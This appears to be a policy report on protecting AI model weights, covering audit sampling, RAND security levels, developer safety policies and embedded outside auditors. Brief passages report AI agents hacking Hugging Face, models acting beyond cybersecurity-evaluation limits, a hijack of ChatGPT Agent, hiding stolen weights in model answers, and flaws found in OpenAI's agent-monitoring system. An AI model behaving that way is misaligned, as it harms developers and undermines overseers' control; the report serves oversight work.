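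A bug bounty, like the one OpenAI runs, is open to outsiders who follow the company's rules and test only the systems it lists. It has no fixed end, and it can attract people with skills that no single testing firm has. But most programmes forbid tricking employees and breaking into buildings. Participants can also attack only what they can reach, which includes a company's website and applications but not an isolated training cluster. They choose where to spend their time, so a month with few reports may be due to strong defences or low rewards.

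| Test | Who sets the targets | Usual length | What a customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The company and the testers agree on a list of systems | Days to weeks | A summary, sometimes without findings |
| Red team exercise | The company sets a goal; the attackers choose the route | Weeks to months | Usually nothing, or a mention that it took place |
| Bug bounty | The company publishes a list; participants choose from it | Open-ended | The rules, and sometimes totals of reports or payments |

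### What a sample can miss

Most tests in a certification audit check only a sample. Linford & Co gives the example of a company with 389 employees, all of whom must attend security training. The auditor picks 25 of them. If all 25 attended, the control passes. If one did not, the auditor enlarges the sample to 40, and after a second failure to 60. After a third, the auditor stops and concludes that the control isn't working.

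If a control fails in a share *p* of all cases, the chance that *n* random checks all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a control that fails 5% of the time, the chance that 25 checks find nothing is 0.95^25, or about 28%. For one that fails 1% of the time, it is about 78%. These figures assume a large population. In a group of 389 people, the auditor would be slightly more likely to find a failure.

| How often the control fails | Chance that 25 checks all pass | Chance that 60 checks all pass |
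|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |

The larger samples give a weak control extra chances to pass. Under the procedure above, a control that fails 5% of the time would pass the test about half the time, and one that fails 10% of the time would pass about one time in eight. A reader of the full report would at least see the exceptions that led to the larger sample.

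Linford & Co aims for at least 90% confidence with these samples, but a confidence level is only meaningful alongside a failure rate. After 25 checks that find no failures, an auditor can be 90% confident that the control fails less than about 9% of the time. That may be good enough for security training, because if 9% of employees missed the course, the other 91% would still be better at spotting a fraudulent email.

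Auditors take even smaller samples of controls that happen rarely. For a monthly check, Linford & Co would examine three months of the year, and a single failure would count against the control. If the audited company skipped the check in only one month, the auditor would have a 25% chance of choosing that month.

Access to valuable files is a harder case, because one gap may be enough to let an attacker in. Suppose that a company has 10,000 accounts and that one of them lacks the second login step that protects the others. The failure rate is only 0.01%, but an auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has a 0.25% chance of finding the gap, and one who checks 60 has a 0.6% chance. To have a 90% chance, the auditor would need to check 9,000 accounts. An attacker can instead try a stolen password on every account he knows of.

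### How auditors can answer

An auditor could reply that random sampling is the wrong way to test for such a gap. Sampling is meant to check whether people generally follow a procedure, and it suits work that people do by hand, such as approving requests or attending training. Linford & Co considers a control's risk when it sets the sample size, and lets auditors select some samples by judgement instead of at random. An auditor worried about administrators can check every administrator's account and fewer of the others.

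When a computer records a setting, the auditor can often test every instance instead of a sample. For example, a company can export a list of all 10,000 accounts with their login settings, and a short program can quickly find any account without a second login step. Sometimes a single central setting imposes the rule on everyone, and the auditor can test that setting and the process for changing it. Testing every account on the list removes the risk that a sample misses an exception, but it won't find an account on a forgotten server that the list leaves out. The completeness of the list therefore deserves as much attention as the size of the sample.

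Automated monitoring can catch problems between audits. Software can check settings against the company's rules every hour and alert someone when an account breaks them, so a gap that opens in May can be found before an audit in December. The auditor can then test whether the alerts work and whether staff respond. Since June 2026, AWS has offered its SOC reports in a machine-readable format, which should help customers compare them, but this differs from monitoring because the auditor's evidence still comes from a fixed period in the past.

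A sensible company uses several controls. An attacker who finds an unprotected account may still need an approved laptop, a second person's consent to reach the model weights, and a way to send out a very large file without setting off an alarm. If three controls each failed 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three would fail in one of every 8,000 attempts on average.

Security controls often fail together because their failures have a common cause. A forgotten server is likely to lack the login rule, the monitoring and the limit on outgoing data, and an administrator with enough access may be able to switch off several controls quickly. Auditors who test each control separately can confirm that each one usually works, but somebody has to trace or attempt the whole route to the model weights to find out whether one mistake or one person can defeat several controls.

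## The case for measuring security against named attackers

Requiring two people to approve access to model weights stops an outsider with one stolen password, but an intelligence service might get around this by bribing one employee and threatening another. Supporters of measuring security against named attackers therefore argue that "secure" means little unless a developer says which attackers it can stop. They want each developer to do so and to show evidence.

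The standards behind most trust portals let the company set its own promises and its own limits on risk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) starts from the attacker instead, arguing that AI data centres concentrate so much value in one place that their threat model has to include capable states and sophisticated insiders. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from NIST, the US government's standards institute, looks for gaps between the threats to these centres and their protection.

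Naming an attacker also makes a claim easier to disprove. If a developer says it has reached SL3 and an ordinary criminal group then steals its weights, the claim was probably wrong. A statement that the company's controls "align with industry standards" could still be true after the same theft.

### Turning SL3 into a checklist

RAND's 2024 study described each security level in broad terms, which left assessors a lot of room for interpretation. The list of 262 controls that RAND published in August 2026 leaves less room. The controls should protect model weights against organised crime and insiders, and they address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. The 2024 study listed 38 vectors for attackers of every strength, so the new list presumably doesn't cover some that mainly states can use. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

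RAND adapted these controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that NIST maintains and US federal agencies must use. Many assessors therefore already know how to check them. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, a logging control requires certain parts of a system to record events but lets the organisation decide which parts. The US government's FedRAMP scheme fills in this blank by requiring applicants to include at least every system and network component that can keep such records. A list built around a particular attacker can also fill in the blanks, so that a company cannot pick the most convenient answer.

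NIST gives assessors three methods for checking a control: examine, interview and test. For the logging control, an assessor would first examine the settings on every server that holds weights. Next, the assessor would interview the security staff about who reads the records and what would alarm them. Finally, the assessor could copy a dummy weight file from one of the servers to see whether a record appears and anybody reacts.

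In a separate table of controls for model weights, RAND tells developers to encrypt the weights and give access only to authorised staff. A stolen encrypted file is useless without the key, so an assessor would concentrate on the key, checking which people and programs can use it, why each needs to, and whether an ordinary employee's account can decrypt a test file. The assessor would also have to examine the machines that run the model, because most of them hold the weights unencrypted in memory while the model is working.

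A limit on how fast data can leave the network is easier to test. It works because weight files are large. The table shows how long it would take a thief to send out a two-terabyte file.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to send two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
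| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

An assessor could send out a large dummy file and time the transfer, then look for other ways out of the network that have no speed limit. At the lower speeds, security staff would have days or months to notice a theft. A patient thief might hide pieces of the weights in what look like the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced. The aim is to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, as a step from SL3 towards SL4.

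An outsider can learn more about the security of the weights from these checks than from a general audit, but even a perfect score on 262 controls would not show that a criminal group would fail to steal them. A company could test this more directly by hiring attackers and giving them the budget RAND assumes for such a group, up to $1 million. That is expensive for a security test but a very small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

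Naming the attacker does not make the assessment independent. Under the catalogue's control on assessments, the organisation selects the assessor and writes the plan that sets the scope. A company could follow this control and still choose a lenient assessor or leave a problematic server out of scope.

### Designs for SL5

The highest level, SL5, now also has detailed requirements in draft. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others. The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work at that level now. The draft therefore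 concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

The draft is a set of additions to NIST's catalogue. A related online tool, *SL5 Control Catalog*, starts from the US Defense Department's rules for cloud providers that handle secret information. Users can then add assumptions about whom to distrust, including the AI model itself and the firms that build the data centre. Two of the tool's four options are still placeholders.

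The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and running the model. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility and may run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent the theft of the weights even if every other defence fails. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows have to carry it on encrypted storage devices.

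A developer cannot meet some of the requirements alone. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine, but they note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for part of this protection. Chip makers need years to add such features. Components may also arrive from suppliers with weaknesses already built in. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Commerce Department map these supply chains and discourage the use of Chinese components. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data.

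The draft borrows its building rules from the US government's standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, but changes them so that the company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether the facility meets the requirements. A developer could thus adopt the strictest standard yet written for AI, and the public would still have only the developer's word that it complies.

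RAND's design for secure inference data centres deals with a narrower problem, because these centres would only run finished models. The design divides the system into parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. It keeps features to a minimum and uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified) for the components that need the most assurance. An assessor could check a proof or a one-way device more conclusively than a policy that employees are supposed to follow.

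The restrictions on these centres make them harder to run, because the software is fixed and engineers can't keep adjusting the system as they would on an ordinary server. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes, so the evidence so far comes from engineering arguments rather than from a centre that has withstood an attack.

### What the developers promise

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on the most serious risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under these policies, the developer generally tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards and security if it has.

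Anthropic used to name the attackers it meant to defend against. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees. It also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not a state operation that used new methods to target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

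The standard specified the attackers but was vague about what counted as success. Anthropic promised to evaluate whether it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the lack of a numerical threshold, without which auditors have no agreed point at which Anthropic fails. Under the policy in force in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic expected independent experts to validate its threat modelling and attack its systems, and auditors to test samples of its controls. It promised to share the findings with its management, but not with the public.

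Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The edition in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and the old safety levels now appear in an appendix. It also has rules for outside review of the Risk Reports. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request such a review since April and must approve the reviewers.

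A review of a Risk Report is much broader than a security audit. The reports cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February is roughly a hundred pages long and covers the security of the weights in an appendix of about two pages. A reviewer could examine Anthropic's reasoning about all these dangers and spend little time on whether someone could steal the weights.

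OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". The June 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* highlights one unusual commitment in the framework: a model that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level needs additional security during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. The essay supports the principle but finds the details of the extra security vague or missing.

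The April 2025 version of the framework also called for regular third-party audits and periodic public summaries of the findings. The audits were supposed to cover compliance with standards and robustness against identified threats. The SOC 2 and ISO documents on OpenAI's trust portal are evidence of compliance, but none rates OpenAI's defences against a particular attacker.

Google DeepMind made the most direct use of RAND's scale. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at roughly SL2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks and roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Readers can look up which attackers those levels should stop, but they still need someone to confirm that Google has reached them.

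### The ratings of 2026

Such a confirmation appeared to come on 4 December 2026, when the Financial Times reported unverified ratings at or just below SL3 for OpenAI and Anthropic. But Daily Sabah, Protothema and other outlets that covered the ratings do not name the assessors or report whether they inspected systems or only read documents. An assessor who had tested all 262 of RAND's controls and one who had compared a company's policies with the 2024 study could both report "SL3", but the first rating would deserve far more trust.

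Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. It is unclear whether she took part in the assessments. In June, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had called the companies' security "broadly equivalent" to SL3, also without describing a formal assessment.

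Anthropic's own account is more informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes the report's appendix on model weight security. Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that combine several previously unknown software flaws. It said that no other leading developer could yet stop those attackers either. This claim is weaker evidence than the admission about its own defences, because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors.

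The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may partly explain a rating just below SL3, since RAND's definition of that level includes insiders. Anthropic exceeds SL3 in other respects. It allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* classes as an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, though through the network rather than the hardware limits SL4 would require. A buyer or regulator would learn more from separate ratings for insiders, software, buildings and suppliers, because a single rating hides these differences.

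Anthropic listed ten controls in the August report, including hardware security keys, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. It attached caveats to six of them but blacked these out, and readers can't tell which six controls they apply to. Anthropic has good reason to hide them, because a list of exceptions would help an attacker. But an outsider can't know whether the two-person rule, for example, applies to everyone.

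The report also contains risk ratings, which are easy to confuse with security levels. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This estimate covers harm from the models' own behaviour, not how well Anthropic guards the weights. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much the company disclosed voluntarily, assuming it had not left out the worst.

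Less is public about OpenAI. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its security, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Babel. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, required fingerprint scans for some rooms and told fewer employees about new algorithms. To protect the weights, it blocked internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them. This account comes from sources at OpenAI, not from an outside assessment.

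In the replies that Protothema reported, neither company disputed the December ratings. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said defence against advanced state attackers needed more investment and that governments and industry had to work on it together. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to", according to Free Press Journal (2026).

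### Judgement and faster attackers

Critics can object that a security level looks like a measurement but depends on opinion. RAND researchers Comer and Young (2026) met this problem in a project to plan an AI data centre that could withstand a state attacker. They used a structured method called STPA, which begins with the losses an organisation must prevent and works back to the requirements for preventing them. The method helped, but they found that they could refine the plan accurately only with subject-matter experts. Two competent experts might therefore give the same company different ratings.

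Supporters can reply that every audit involves judgement, and that naming the attacker at least makes the judgement explicit enough to challenge. They could also bring in people who know more about state attacks. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise with the companies. IFP, an American think tank, proposed in August 2026 that defence and intelligence agencies and the government's AI standards centre agree on guidelines against the theft of model weights and test them in a government facility. This would give ratings a better basis, but outsiders might not be allowed to read the evidence.

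A harder problem is that attackers are improving. RAND defines attackers by people, time and money, and AI changes what a given number of people can do. If a lone hacker with AI tools could do the work of ten professionals, a company would need defences against criminal groups to stop individuals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI systems' capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that rate they would nearly triple in six months and grow eightfold in twelve, the period in which RAND expects a company to put its SL3 controls in place. Benchmark results do not translate directly into successful break-ins, and defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. But according to the blog post on its August report, Anthropic expects attackers to gain ground because models are improving faster than defences.

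A security control can quickly become inadequate as attackers get faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A rule that gives staff 30 days to install a security update would have been reasonable in 2022 but is inadequate in 2026. An auditor who checked only whether staff met the deadline would still pass the control.

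This is a stronger argument for dating every rating and repeating the assessment often than against naming attackers. The goal of stopping a criminal group can stay the same while the controls it requires change. A company that treated RAND's 262 controls as permanent would lose that advantage, and its rating would become another certificate of compliance with a fixed list.

### What isolation costs

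Strong defences also slow research. Rosen said that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, and that these steps could delay new models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the SL5 draft could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, as developers may want to do. The data centres have to exchange large amounts of data during training, and this traffic might exceed the draft's limit on an enclave's connection. One speculative alternative in the draft is to carry updates between sites on physical storage once a day.

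A developer that takes on these burdens alone may fall behind its competitors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that plans which ignore the burden on companies and their staff will lead to more inaction. It suggests starting with internal models that pose more risk than the company's public ones, such as versions without safeguards. These should have protection against at least the standard operations of capable states. Fewer people need access to such models and no customers do, so isolating them would disrupt less of the business.

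Thiergart and colleagues have a similar case in mind. They expect SL5 to be most useful to a company close to automating AI research, because its models would then be more valuable for internal use than for serving customers. Cutting off the outside world would therefore lose it fewer sales. But the company would also be in its fastest period of research, when delays do the most harm, and it would have to decide on the buildings and chips years before it knew whether it needed them.

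## The case for auditors with inside access

An outside expert who agreed to confidentiality could read the caveats that Anthropic blacked out in its August 2026 risk report, compare them with the company's systems and tell the public whether the controls still work. Supporters of inside access want such experts to examine every leading AI company.

### Experts who may see what the public may not

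Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) made this case in January in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes an expert, so publishing more would not be enough to show whether a company is secure. But they don't want to rely on companies "checking their own homework", because a company in a hurry to release a product has reasons to judge itself leniently. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by reading a company's private records and publishing an opinion that investors can use.

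Brundage and colleagues use the term "frontier AI audit" for a review in which outside experts would use non-public information to check a leading developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The experts might read internal logs, question staff or test a model without its safeguards.

The audit would cover the whole company, since an accurate finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a developer might protect its public API well but leave the servers that store its weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company uses its computing hardware and makes decisions, as well as its models and software. Records of computing use might reveal a cluster running a model that nobody had mentioned, which would need its own copy of the weights.

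These audits would cover four areas: information security, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on them. Information security risks include sabotage and the theft of weights, research and customer data. Brundage and colleagues do not discuss SOC 2 or ISO 27001 in their main text, but they note that security has more established assessors, such as penetration testers, than other areas do. A company could hire these specialists separately, as long as the lead auditor sees their findings and looks for gaps between them. A SOC 2 report would be one piece of evidence among many in such an audit.

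Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain work and influence if audits became standard. They also know from experience what companies withhold.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor might spend three weeks testing a model through an API or several years with access to everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to distinguish such audits. These levels measure how much confidence an audit gives, while RAND's security levels measure how strong a defence is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company had reached only SL2.

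| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What they take on trust | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents about it | Most of what the company tells them | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of logs, security documents and incident records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving them | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
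| AAL-3: high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | Very little | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in cryptography |

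The authors describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

The lower two levels are mainly useful for finding honest mistakes and sloppy work. At AAL-1, auditors still rely heavily on the company's formal statements. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mostly on evidence they gather themselves, but a company that tried to deceive them could probably succeed. AAL-3 auditors should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is for someone who expects the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat and so would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for AAL-4 from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI.

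They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. AAL-1 was possible by January 2026, and they count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. AAL-2 still required agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets, and they thought these could be ready by mid-2026. Both levels give outsiders more than a company's self-assessment, at a cost that a leading developer can easily afford. They would reserve higher levels for cases where an auditor's mistake would do more harm or the company has strong incentives to cut corners.

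AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to show that nobody had left anything important out. They can examine every server on a list and still miss weights that somebody carried out of a data centre on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers and "compute accounting", which means tracking how a company uses its chips so that it can't easily hide a large training run.

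Second, auditors need a way to check the most sensitive information without exposing it. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs may help, because they let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else. But they still take too much computing power for practical use at scale.

A company can switch off a safeguard in seconds, so auditors would need monitoring that detects such changes and prompts a new check. The authors thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

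### Checking one claim at each level

Suppose that a developer claims that fewer than 50 people can copy its model weights.

In an AAL-1 audit, the company would give the auditors a written statement and perhaps a list of 43 names. The auditors could ask the head of security how the company made the list, and they could compare the list with the access policy. If another document named 60 people, they would notice the contradiction. If all the documents agreed, they could report only that they had found no sign that the claim was false.

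AAL-2 auditors would inspect the permissions directly. They might export the settings of the main storage system and find the same 43 people, plus an automated account that 30 other engineers can use and six administrators who can give themselves access. In that case, as many as 79 people could copy the weights, even though nobody had lied. The auditors could also ask an engineer who is not on the list to try to copy a dummy file. But if they sampled only the main storage system, they would miss a copy on a research server.

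At AAL-3, the auditors could search every system for other copies and use computing records to find servers that run the model but are missing from the company's list. Monitoring would alert them when the company gave somebody new access, so the count would stay current. They would still depend on that monitoring, which a few colluding administrators might be able to falsify.

AAL-4 auditors would try to avoid relying on the administrators by using hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. If the weights can be decrypted only on chips running approved software, the auditors can check those statements instead. Separate teams would repeat the work, inspect buildings without warning and try to defeat the checks. The auditors still might not be able to tell whether somebody had copied the weights before the system was in place.

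### From testing models to working inside

Most outside assessments of AI companies have tested models shortly before release. OpenAI says in its account of external testing that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, let it read the model's unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR's access was close to what Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-1.

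Specialists from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came closer to a security audit in July 2025, when they attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI had given them early access to learn how the system worked. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers could not use either. But when they combined the two with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

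An assessor who rated each flaw separately might have dismissed both, so the exercise supports giving skilled attackers time and knowledge of the system. But CAISI tested the security of a product and its users' accounts, not whether anyone could reach OpenAI's weights.

In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

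The researchers found flaws. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact sensitive information from the broad public summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to do so in some earlier evaluations. They expected more transparency in future.

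A second project that summer had better terms. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. They stated in the published account, reposted as beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI had made no redactions important to their conclusions except where they said so. Readers can at least tell where important evidence is missing, unlike in the pilot's summary.

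### Promises of employee-level access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match the pledge. The same month, OpenAI set out principles for these assessments. Under these principles, the company and the assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and the assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. The assessors should control their own findings, but the company may protect sensitive information.

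Anthropic and OpenAI took a harder line in private, according to two unnamed people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October. They said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic disputed that the sources' account described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

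Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could require approval of its first reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and said the agreements would also support its commitments under the White House accord. The table also includes the summer pilot and Anthropic's plan.

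| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, at OpenAI (pilot) | The system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents | Three weeks; public summary only |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
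| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Not settled in October 2026 | Not settled in October 2026 |

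Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how many conditions "deep access" can come with. Apollo's researchers may see relevant code, training data and records of training runs, and may query unfinished versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees the researchers can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. Any follow-up on confidential information must go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

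The publication terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, follow a similar pattern. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain how the removal makes the conclusion harder to judge. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Without that right, readers could mistake a refusal for a lack of findings. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw a negative conclusion whenever a company refuses access without good reason.

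On the AAL scale, Apollo's pilot has some features of AAL-2, since it lasts for months and includes internal records and conversations with staff. But Apollo covers only one kind of risk, and an auditor who can speak only to people the company selects is less likely to hear about a problem the company wants to hide.

Apollo calls the pilot a first step. For a truly independent assessment, it wants the same access as an employee, including to records a developer might prefer to conceal, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short, restrict whom the assessors can talk to, and give no access to the company's internal chat. None covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI also saw the terms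 as a retreat. They may have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their point about access.

### What the assessors are there to examine

The announced agreements to put independent evaluators inside OpenAI cover how models behave and whether safeguards would catch misbehaviour. None covers whether a criminal group or a foreign state could steal the weights. A customer or official could mistake these evaluations for a check on the company's security, so they should read the remit of each agreement.

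METR has similar priorities when it sets its own agenda. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend), its control over internal agents, and how much AI is speeding up its research. In the autumn, METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR's list of publications describes as covering misalignment and automated research. Neither section included the appendix on protecting the model weights.

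The work is indirectly relevant to theft. An AI agent with an employee's permissions is a kind of insider, and a monitoring system like the one METR and Redwood tested might catch it if it tried to copy the weights. But the assessors would learn little about other routes to the weights, such as stolen passwords, bribed engineers or forgotten backups, unless someone expanded the scope of their assessment.

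An auditor who can read OpenAI's source code and question its engineers could also examine the access permissions on its stored model weights. The company and the auditor would have to agree to this, and the auditor would need people who know how intelligence services break into networks, which is a different skill from testing models for deception.

### Auditors as a way in

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. The Indian Express reports that two measures are under discussion: having employees watch the evaluators as they work, and requiring evaluators to stay away from other AI companies during the assignment.

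Audits could also unintentionally help attackers. An intelligence service that cannot bribe an engineer at OpenAI could try to bribe an auditor who has access to the same files for four months. Auditing firms may be easier targets than the companies they examine. METR, for example, is a small organisation with only a Type 1 SOC 2 report.

Testing outside the company's premises also carries risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which models had acted beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity evaluations. Some cybersecurity evaluations lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so a weakness in the tester's setup can matter more than it would in ordinary use.

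Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards against leaks from other fields. Auditors can work on site with monitored devices, as the METR and Redwood researchers did. A company can check auditors' backgrounds and divide sensitive information among them so that no one person sees everything. In mergers, "clean teams" read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where they could use them. Auditors who leak would face contractual penalties and professional sanctions.

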